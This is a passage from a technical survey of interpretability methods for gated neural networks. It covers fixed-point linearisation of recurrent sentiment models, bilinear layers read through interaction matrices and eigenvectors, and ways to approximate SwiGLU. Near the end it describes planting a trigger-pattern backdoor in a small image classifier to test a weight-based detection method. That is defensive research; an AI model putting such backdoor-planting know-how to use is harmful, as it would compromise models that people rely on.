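Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, replaces the feed-forward layers with a trained substitute, so it doesn't have to divide credit between the factors of the products in those layers. The substitute approximates the layers' output with features that are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt. This makes the input to each feature a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the substitute's errors, so they can draw the computation as a graph.

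The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended where it did, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They test their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graphs.

The methods therefore disagree about which products to freeze and which to divide.

| Method | Attention weights | Gate after Swish | Gates in a recurrent memory |
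|---|---|---|---|
| Golden's detached Jacobian | frozen | frozen | not covered |
| Relevance patching | frozen | half the credit | not covered |
| Circuit tracing | frozen | layer replaced | not covered |
| MambaLRP | not covered | half the credit | frozen |
| DeltaTrace | share from two runs | share from two runs | share from two runs |

Most of the tests above change whole heads, layers, neurons or tokens. To test how a rule treats a gate, researchers could patch the gate and the signal separately. They would take the gate's value from a second text while keeping the signal from the first, then do the reverse, and then patch both. Signal-take-all gives the gate no credit, so under this rule patching the gate alone should not change the output. If the output does change, the rule has missed an effect of the gate on that pair of texts.

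The same three runs also measure the joint effect, which is the change from patching both factors minus the two separate changes. If a gate goes from 0 to 1 and its signal from 0 to 3, patching either one alone leaves the product at 0, and patching both raises it to 3, so the whole change is a joint effect. More patching of these two factors can't determine how much of the 3 belongs to the gate, because every way of dividing it is consistent with the same four outputs.

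## Linearising a recurrent network around selected states

A network's tangent map is accurate near the point where it is computed and unreliable further away. Attribution methods have to explain whatever input the user supplies, but researchers studying how a recurrent network works can choose that point. They treat the network as a dynamical system, a fixed rule that turns one state into the next, and look for states that the rule barely changes. A tangent map computed at such a state can describe how the network holds and updates information over many steps.

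### Fixed points and slow points

One step of an LSTM or GRU has the form h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where h is the state and x the input. A fixed point is a state h* that stays the same when the input is zero, so h* = F(h*, 0). *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to recurrent networks and gives the usual classification. A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small push, unstable if the network moves away, and a saddle if the outcome depends on the direction of the push. A slow point is a state that changes only slightly in one step.

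David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a numerical search for both kinds of point in 2013. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used it with the loss

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²,

where N is the number of units. They started from many states that the network visits while reading real text, adjusted each one to reduce q, and kept the results with q below 10^−8. At that threshold, a typical unit changes by at most about 0.0001 per step.

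Near such a point, the tangent map gives the linearised update

h(t) − h* ≈ J_rec (h(t−1) − h*) + J_inp x(t).

The recurrent Jacobian J_rec contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state, and the input Jacobian J_inp contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the input. Both are evaluated at h* and zero input. The formula has no constant term because F(h*, 0) equals h* at a fixed point. At a slow point, the formula omits the small drift F(h*, 0) − h*.

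In this approximation, the effects of the words add up. A word that the network reads n steps before the end contributes (J_rec)^n J_inp x, whatever the other words are.

### The one-step Jacobian of a GRU

*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) derives the recurrent Jacobian of a GRU. In the notation used above, with h for the old state, the Jacobian is the sum of four terms. The slopes of the candidate, the reset gate and the update gate are k′ = 1 − k², r′ = r(1 − r) and u′ = u(1 − u), and diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal.

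| Term | Source | Present if the gates are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1 − u) | the part of the old state that the network keeps | yes |
| diag(u ⊙ k′) Uk diag(r) | the old state's effect on the candidate | yes |
| diag(u ⊙ k′) Uk diag(h ⊙ r′) Ur | the reset gate's response to the old state | no |
| diag((k − h) ⊙ u′) Uu | the update gate's response to the old state | no |

The last two terms exist only because the gates depend on the state. At a fixed point, the last term vanishes. The new state is a mixture of h and k, and it can equal h only if k = h. Mixing two equal quantities gives the same result in any proportion, so a small change in the update gate has no effect. For the same reason, the update gate does not affect where the fixed points are, as Can and colleagues note.

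At a slow point, the update gate's term is small because (k − h) ⊙ u′ equals the change in state during that step multiplied by 1 − u. Freezing the update gate therefore gives nearly correct slopes there, but can give very wrong ones elsewhere. The reset gate's term generally remains. An LSTM has separate input and forget gates, so their effects do not generally cancel.

For example, a one-unit GRU might have a fixed point where the state h and candidate k are both 0.5, the update gate u is 0.1 and the reset gate r is 0.8, with recurrent weights Uk = Ur = 1. The candidate's slope is 0.75 and the reset gate's is 0.16. The first two terms of the full slope are 1 − u = 0.9 and 0.1 · 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.06. The reset gate's term is 0.1 · 0.75 · 0.5 · 0.16 = 0.006. The full slope is 0.966, compared with 0.960 if the gates are frozen.

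### Eigenvalues as memory times

An eigenvector of J_rec is a direction that the linearised step only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. (Complex eigenvalues also rotate the state, and their magnitude gives the scaling.) After n steps, a displacement in that direction is λ^n times its original size. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert this into a time constant,

τ = |1 / ln|λ||,

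which for a decaying direction is the number of steps until about 37% of the displacement remains. If λ = 0.999, then ln λ is about −0.0010005, so τ is about 1,000 steps.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Share left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | about 0.000001% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |

Memory times are very sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue when it is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.998 halves the time constant. In the one-unit GRU, the full slope of 0.966 gives a memory of about 29 steps, but freezing the gates gives only about 24.

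### How gates create slow directions

A closed update gate is enough to create a slow direction. If a GRU unit's update gate u is 0, the unit keeps its old value, so its row of the Jacobian has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which guarantees an eigenvalue of 1. If half of the units have closed update gates, at least half of the eigenvalues are 1.

Can and colleagues worked out how the eigenvalues are distributed in large networks with random weights. A GRU's update gate and an LSTM's forget gate gather eigenvalues near 1. The GRU's reset gate controls how far the eigenvalues spread from the origin, which affects whether the network is stable. All the LSTM's gates influence this spread to some degree.

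*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) analyses a related model in continuous time, where a displacement neither grows nor fades if its eigenvalue is 0, rather than 1 as in discrete time. Such a network is marginally stable if some displacements persist in this way and none grow. Ungated networks usually need precisely tuned weights to be marginally stable. With update gates that act as perfect switches, the model is marginally stable over a wide range of weight scales, from 2 to about 6.2 in the simplest case. Without switch-like gates, it becomes chaotic when the weight scale exceeds 2.

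They also simulated a network with steep gates that were not perfect switches. An input along a slow direction left a trace long after it ended, while the traces of inputs in other directions faded quickly. The state was still slightly unstable, so the network would eventually lose the memory.

Later work finds similar effects in other models. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) reports many marginally stable fixed points in a network with binary gates, at weight scales where the ungated version has no stable fixed point. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) identifies the same stabilising mechanism in a gated network that retrieves stored patterns.

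The theory for random weights explains why gated networks can easily form slow directions, but finding out which ones a trained network uses requires analysing that network.

### A line of slow points for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state. The state started near the centre and drifted one way for positive reviews and the other way for negative ones.

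The search found about 500 slow points along a curve aligned with the output weights. Changes along most directions at these points faded quickly. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. When the researchers restarted the network from states it had visited, with no further input, it settled within a few steps.

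This arrangement is an approximate line attractor. The state returns quickly to the line but can rest almost anywhere along it, so its position can store a running total. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" push the state in opposite directions along the line, and neutral words hardly move it.

The eigenvectors describe this process in more detail. For the slowest direction, a word's lasting effect is approximately

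r (ℓ · J_inp x),

where ℓ is the left eigenvector and r the right eigenvector. The number ℓ · J_inp x measures how much of the word's immediate effect the network will retain, and r gives the direction in which the state moves. Across the slow points, this number was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones, while r pointed along the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network mostly counts positive and negative words.

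The linearised dynamics were tested by predicting each next state from the true current state, using the Jacobians at the nearest slow point. The error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the vector has length 10 and a word moves it by 1, predicting no movement also gives an error of about 10%.

Over many steps, the small errors accumulated and the linearised trajectory diverged from the real one. The linearised model classified much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the accumulated errors caused the poor result, not a general inability of linear models to do the task.

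Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar lines in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The table gives test accuracies. The bag-of-words model adds up one weight per word and ignores word order.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB film reviews | Stanford film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
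| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network. The networks' similar mechanisms may therefore reflect the simplicity of the task as much as a general tendency of recurrent networks. On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by about two percentage points, which counting words along a line cannot explain.

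### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the source of this advantage. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near that of the bag-of-words model, so the network had been using word order.

A single linear update cannot represent negation. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the sentiment and "bad" subtracts 1. For "not good" to score −1, a linear model must give "not" a score of −2. But then "not bad" scores −3 instead of +1. "Not" has to change the effect of the next word, but in a linear model every word has the same effect regardless of what precedes it.

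Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained networks on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The modifiers moved the state away from the line, and the same word then had a different effect. To measure that effect, the researchers linearised the update in the next word alone:

h(t) − F(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp(h_mod) x(t),

where h_mod is the state just after the modifier. This state is not a fixed point, so the tangent gives only the immediate effect of the next word. In the toy network, its estimate of the change in output averaged about 92% of the true change.

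They then measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian of a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Words with large effects included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "two", "poisoning" and "zero". "Zero" is a plausible modifier in reviews because it often comes before "stars".

Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states after modifier words. Negating words lay on one side of this plane and intensifying words on the other. The displacements faded with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other, so a modifier affected only the next several words.

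To test how much these directions matter, the researchers removed the state's component along them at every step, using three dimensions instead of two. Accuracy fell about as much as it did after shuffling the words. Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect. This is stronger evidence than the Jacobians alone, because it comes from running the full network.

They also found a compact formula for the changes:

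J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σₚ ((h_mod − h*) · mₚ) Aₚ.

Each vector mₚ measures how far the modifier has moved the state in one direction, and the matrix Aₚ gives the resulting change in the effects of words. One term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. Multiplying this Jacobian by the next word produces terms that multiply the state's displacement by the word, which is the kind of interaction a tensor contraction describes.

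Adding these interactions to a bag-of-words model recovered most of the GRU's advantage. The extended model had 400 modifiers with fading effects, three additional sets of word weights, and adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. It reached 95.63% on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for the basic bag-of-words model in the same study and 95.84% for the GRU. A version with modifiers but no adjustments for position reached 95.40%.

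The GRU's equations suggest one way its gates could produce these effects. Its input Jacobian contains the term diag((k − h) ⊙ u′) Wu, which vanishes at a fixed point for the same reason as the corresponding recurrent term. A word therefore has almost no first-order effect through the update gate when the state is on the line, but it can have one off the line, where k and h can differ. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not measure the gates' separate contributions. All of their gated networks handled modifiers, but the plain recurrent network did not. They attribute its failure to difficulties in training, not to a limit on what such networks can compute.

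### Learning where to linearise

The ordinary method finds a collection of slow points but gives no rule for choosing one at each step. Picking the nearest point is a guess, and errors accumulate when the linearised system runs by itself. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) address both problems in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* by training a linearised system alongside the network.

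The linearised system has its own state, a(t). At each step, a small additional network E chooses an expansion point e(t), and the system takes one linear step around it. With zero as the reference input, the equations are

e(t) = E(a(t−1)),

a(t) − e(t) = J_rec(e(t)) (a(t−1) − e(t)) + J_inp(e(t)) x(t).

Both Jacobians come from the original network, F. Training minimises the sum of four quantities, each with its own weight:

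- the original network's error on the task
- the linearised system's error on the task
- ‖e(t) − F(e(t), 0)‖², which keeps the expansion points close to fixed points
- ‖a(t) − h(t)‖², which keeps the two states close together

Each step is linear once E has set the expansion point, but that point depends on the state, so the system as a whole is nonlinear. It can switch between linear models or vary them continuously along a line of slow points.

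Smith and colleagues tested the method on two artificial tasks. In one, a GRU had to store the latest nonzero value on each of three channels. In the other, a plain recurrent network had to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on the context. They ran the switching system through whole 25-step sequences and repeated the experiment with ten sets of random starting weights. On both tasks, the switching system's error was much smaller than that of ordinary linearisation, even though the ordinary method started every prediction from the network's true previous state.

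However, the comparison involves two different networks, because training with the linearised system also changes F. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight combinations of stored values, with saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points instead, even when training started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The lower error could therefore come from better expansion points, a network that is easier to linearise, or both. Training E while keeping F fixed would separate these causes and also show how well the method explains an existing network.

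In a third experiment, the GRU was part of a model of neural activity in a monkey making reaching movements. The switching system used essentially the same linear dynamics at every step of every trial. Joint training did not seem to be responsible for this, because the model trained without the switching system also had a single fixed point. A gated network can behave almost linearly over the states it visits, even though no region of its state space is exactly linear.

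Smith and colleagues did not test the method on sentiment. It could work less well on modifier words, because the training loss pushes expansion points towards fixed points, whereas the Yelp GRU represented "not" and "extremely" by moving its state off the line of slow points.

### The Hartman–Grobman objection

Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem to support linearising at fixed points. According to this theorem, the dynamics near a hyperbolic fixed point are qualitatively the same as those of the linearisation. For a network that updates in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has magnitude 1. The fixed points on a perfect line attractor are not hyperbolic, because a displacement along the line neither grows nor shrinks.

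Two one-dimensional systems show why the condition matters:

h → h − h³ and h → h + h³.

Both systems have a fixed point at 0 with a slope of exactly 1, so they have the same linearisation, under which the state never moves. Starting from 0.1, the first system falls to 0.05 in about 150 steps, while the second rises to 0.2 in about 40. The terms the linearisation omits determine whether the memory fades or grows.

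Trained networks only approximate a line attractor, and an eigenvalue of 0.999 satisfies the theorem's condition. But the theorem applies only within some neighbourhood of the fixed point, and that neighbourhood may be very small. The system h → 0.999h + h³ has a slope of 0.999 at 0, so its linearisation predicts that every displacement fades with a time constant of about 1,000 steps, but any displacement larger than about 0.032 actually grows.

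Smith and colleagues acknowledge the objection but say it has not seemed to be a major problem in practice. They add that their training method might reduce the problem by favouring networks that are well described by switching between linearisations. On the memory task, though, joint training moved the GRU closer to the excluded case. Its new fixed points typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1.

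Krishnamurthy and colleagues also argue that, even where the theorem does not apply, the Jacobian's eigenvalues still show how gates suppress unstable directions and create slow ones. They checked this with Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink along the full network's trajectories. As the update gate became more like a switch, more of these exponents moved towards zero, in agreement with the eigenvalues.

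The objection affects some uses of the Jacobian more than others. Because the network is smooth, the Jacobian predicts a single step accurately close enough to the expansion point, whatever its eigenvalues are. An estimated memory time of 1,000 tokens extrapolates from that single step to many, so it needs more evidence. One could test the estimate by moving the full network's state slightly away from a slow point, running the network with no input, and measuring how much of the displacement remains.

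### Slow manifolds as an alternative

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, raise two further objections. The first is that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively. Recent papers use very different values. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts points with q below 10^−10, while *JEDI* (2026) uses tolerances of 10^−15 for one dataset and 10^−9 for another. Their formulas for q also differ, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, which makes the objection less serious for their sentiment networks.

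The other objection is that one linearisation cannot describe a region with several separate fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues instead fit a curved, low-dimensional surface that attracts nearby states and describe the motion along it with a polynomial.

They applied this to a 100-unit network that makes a choice based on one of two signals. While the signals were on, the network had two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. A curve connected all three points, and a fifth-degree polynomial in one variable described the motion along it. The average error in reconstructing the network's trajectories was about 0.03 on a normalised scale. With the signals off, the state slowly approached a single stable point along a curve that earlier researchers had described as a line attractor.

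The network's choice depended on which side of the unstable point its state was on, and the signal influenced the choice by moving that point along the curve. At one signal strength, the input directly pushed the state towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly. Someone looking only at the direction of that push would have predicted the wrong choice.

Marraffa and colleagues developed their method on networks from neuroscience, not on LSTMs or GRUs trained on text. The method is better suited to describing how the state moves under constant or slowly changing conditions than how it moves during a review, where every word is a new input. Its polynomial also does not give each word a fixed weight.

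## Analysing the product itself as a tensor

Marraffa and colleagues described a network's motion with a polynomial instead of a linear approximation, and a gated product can also be described with a polynomial. If the gate and the signal are both linear functions of the input, their product is exactly quadratic, and standard linear algebra can decompose it. This description holds for every input, so it doesn't require choosing a point to linearise around or a factor to freeze.

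### The bilinear layer and its interaction matrix

Removing Swish from a SwiGLU layer leaves the bilinear layer,

Bilinear(x) = V (Wx ⊙ Zx).

(Many papers write the product as (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).) Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, because a single tensor with three indices describes them completely:

Tₒᵢⱼ = Σₖ Vₒₖ Wₖᵢ Zₖⱼ.

Each entry is the weight that output o gives to the product of inputs i and j. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to the input turns them into ordinary weights, so the tensor also includes the layer's linear and constant terms.

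To study one output, or any weighted combination of outputs, we choose a vector of weights u and contract the tensor with it. This leaves a matrix Q with entries qᵢⱼ = Σₒ uₒTₒᵢⱼ, and the output in direction u is

x′Qx = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls Q an interaction matrix. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum qᵢⱼ + qⱼᵢ affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average therefore makes Q symmetric without changing the output. This symmetric matrix is half the Hessian from the second-derivative test, so the Hessian that rules out linear regions also describes the product completely.

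The symmetric Q is unique, since two different symmetric matrices never give the same quadratic function. Frozen-gate maps are not unique, since many of them reproduce the output at a given input. Exchanging W and Z also leaves Q unchanged, so a bilinear layer has no distinction between gate and signal. This is a problem for signal-take-all, whose scores depend on which factor we call the gate. The half rule avoids this problem. It freezes one of the two copies of x in x′Qx, which gives the scores xᵢ(Qx)ᵢ.

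### Eigenvectors as input patterns

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, which turn the output into a sum of squares:

x′Qx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. There are no cross terms between patterns.

For x₁x₂, Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two positions. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½.

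| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Term | At (4, 3) | At (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | ½ | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −½ | −(x₁ − x₂)²/4 | −0.25 | −12.25 |
| Total | | x₁x₂ | 12 | −12 |

The product is large and positive when the inputs match the first pattern, and large and negative when they match the second. More generally, a unit that multiplies a·x by b·x has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(a·b ± ‖a‖‖b‖). When a and b are perpendicular, as they are here, the two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign.

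The square makes the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary. An image that overlaps with only the positive or only the negative part of a pattern produces a large term, but one that overlaps equally with both produces a small term.

Although Q is unique, eigenvectors are only one way to read it. Yarotsky's construction used a different identity, which writes x₁x₂ with three squares whose patterns are not all perpendicular. Eigenvectors also depend on the units of the inputs. If we first divide x₁ by 10 and adjust the weights to compensate, the eigenvectors of the new matrix give

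x₁x₂ = 2.5(x₁/10 + x₂)² − 2.5(x₁/10 − x₂)².

The function is the same, but the patterns now depend mostly on x₂.

### Patterns in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and images of clothing. Each network had a linear layer that embedded the image, then one bilinear layer, then a linear layer that produced the class scores. For each class, they used the output weights as u to get an interaction matrix, then used the embedding weights to map the matrix's eigenvectors back into images.

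Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the lower part of the digit. Negative patterns were harder to interpret, but they generally matched strokes that indicate another digit. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the researchers, reports that keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The strongest patterns were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

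The patterns were clearest when the researchers added random noise to the images during training. Without noise, the patterns often had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image. These weights show overfitting that a test on ordinary images could miss. The effect of noise also shows that the patterns' legibility depends partly on how the network was trained.

Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one. It had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the picture of the 1. This eigenvector's contribution to the output depends on the square of its dot product with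 the image, so the picture and its negative get the same answer. Two weaker patterns seemed to fit accidents of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

The researchers also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, patterns that cause mistakes when added to an image. An eigenvector is a poor mask because it may overlap with patterns for other digits. They therefore calculated a mask that overlaps with one eigenvector but with none of the others in a set of ten. This required neither training nor running the network. Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy more than randomly rearranged versions did, and made the network mistake more images for a 3. In a network trained without noise, a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. These tests are stronger evidence than the appearance of the patterns because they show that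 the eigenvectors can correctly predict how the network behaves on altered images.

### Negation in a language model

In a deep language model, the final class scores no longer give useful output directions for every layer. Pearce and colleagues instead took directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

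In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions paired a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither feature interacted much with itself, so the output feature depended on both being active.

This circuit closely resembles the product x₁x₂. Its two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal and opposite. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel. Adding a negation feature strengthens the positive term. These two terms alone correlated with the output feature's value at 0.66, and at 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Contextual decomposition measured negation in an LSTM as a joint effect in particular phrases, whereas here the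 interaction can be read from the weights. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

They also tested features more broadly in three models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's value, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. The correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

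The results also depended on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. Reading the interaction matrix requires features learned from data, even though the matrix itself comes entirely from the model's weights.

### The cost of removing the activation

Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the same stories to measure what Swish contributes. The table gives their losses, where lower is better.

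| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss, but this advantage almost vanished when the models trained for the same time. Faster software for SwiGLU could restore the advantage.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) found little difference between the two layers in language models with about 500 million parameters. He also replaced softmax attention with bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of attention scores together. Each score is quadratic in the input, so the attention weights have degree 4, and multiplying by the values gives degree 5. This model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had 10% more parameters.

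Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. His smaller models did much worse with the tensor variants, possibly because he used settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. These experiments suggest that any loss in performance is modest at moderate sizes, but they don't establish how it changes in much larger models.

Normalisation is also an obstacle, because division by a vector's size is not a polynomial. If a bilinear layer has no biases, dividing its input by r divides its output by r². Each eigenvector's term is divided by the same r², so the proportions between terms remain exact, but the size of the output also depends on r. Riggs argues that RMSNorm can be treated as a tensor network too, although the normalisation his models apply to queries and keys cannot.

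### Deeper tensor networks

Each added bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the second layer is a direction in the first layer's output, so it has its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used this to decompose a two-layer digit classifier. With 300 eigenvectors per matrix, however, each class has up to 90,000 patterns after two layers and 27 million after three. They thought the procedure was unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention.

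*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) decomposes all of a network's layers together. Its χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers with a constant added to the input so that it can also represent lower-degree terms. Three layers compute a polynomial of degree 8. With 256 inputs to the first layer plus the constant, the complete tensor would have about 2 × 10^19 entries per class. The algorithm avoids building this tensor by working layer by layer. It calculates how much each direction between two layers contributes to the complete tensor, then removes the directions that contribute least. The algorithm's error bound applies to the tensor, not to the network's accuracy.

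A three-layer network tested on photographs of house numbers kept its accuracy of about 85% when about 70% of its internal dimensions were removed. Analysing each layer separately gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the junctions between layers. Analysing the whole network gave only 2 to 13, because a layer can compute many things that later layers hardly use.

The first two layers were nearly linear, with interactions with the constant making up about 90% of the size of their tensors. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. The last layer's products were still essential, since a linear model reached only 23% accuracy. Deeper networks with important products in every layer would be harder to interpret.

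Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but their own comparison shows a small gap.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

They avoided the normalisation problem by dividing by a single stored average, which they merged into the weights after training. They call their results preliminary.

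A complete tensor also lets researchers compare two networks without choosing test inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that equals 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's at every input. The score averages over Gaussian-distributed inputs, but a formula gives this average directly from the weights, one layer at a time.

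To test it, they trained a one-layer network to label any house-number image containing a small black diamond as a 9. This backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. They then measured how sharply various similarity scores separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor was introduced from those saved after.

| What was compared | Separation |
|---|---|
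| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Complete tensor | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for class 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing with the diamond works best but requires knowing about it in advance. The tensor showed the change and the affected class without that knowledge, though it did not identify the diamond. The comparison also requires an earlier version of the network as a reference. Because it averages over Gaussian inputs, a difference can lower the score even if it appears only on inputs the network would never receive.

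The same score revealed distinct stages in the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show more convincingly that the method detects changes than that it identifies which components caused them. They also acknowledge that the method does not apply to most leading architectures.

### Approximating SwiGLU with a bilinear layer

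*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer in modern language models. A SwiGLU layer has no exact interaction matrix, because Swish is not a polynomial. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that using a bilinear layer therefore requires training a model from scratch.

An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests otherwise. They replaced Swish with z · sigm(ηz), which is Swish at η = 1 and z/2 at η = 0. Starting from TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, they gradually lowered η to 0 over 120 million tokens, then continued training for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (roughly 5% higher perplexity) than in a copy that kept Swish and received the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

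This produces a usable bilinear model with much less training than the original model's 3 trillion tokens. But the interaction matrices describe the converted model, and a similar loss doesn't show that the original made its predictions in the same way.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead keep the original network and calculate the quadratic function closest to it. They assume Gaussian inputs and minimise the average squared error. Their formulas cover both gated and ordinary layers.

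A single SwiGLU unit computes Swish(g) · s. If g and s are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation of the unit is about (0.5g + 0.207)s, which explains about 82% of the variance in its output. When s = 3, the approximation gives the following values.

| g | SwiGLU unit | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.22 | −5.38 |
| −1 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
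| 0 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 11.78 | 6.62 |

The approximation is good for typical gate inputs but fails at the extremes. It cannot close the gate, so at g = −4 its output is about 25 times too large. Extreme inputs are rare under the Gaussian assumption but can still matter, as Ge and colleagues found for the largest gate inputs in their small SwiGLU model.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits. Their quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in its outputs. They also modelled the images more realistically, as a mixture of Gaussians, but the exact formula then required too much computation for this network, so they adjusted the approximation by further training. They used the simpler linear approximation to find important directions in the images. Removing four of them cut the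 original network's accuracy to below 50%, so the approximation had identified information that the network used. The experiment did not include a SwiGLU layer, and the digit images suit the method because a mixture of Gaussians describes them unusually well.

Another option is to design a gate that performs like SwiGLU but leaves recognisable patterns in the weights. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, apply

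σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

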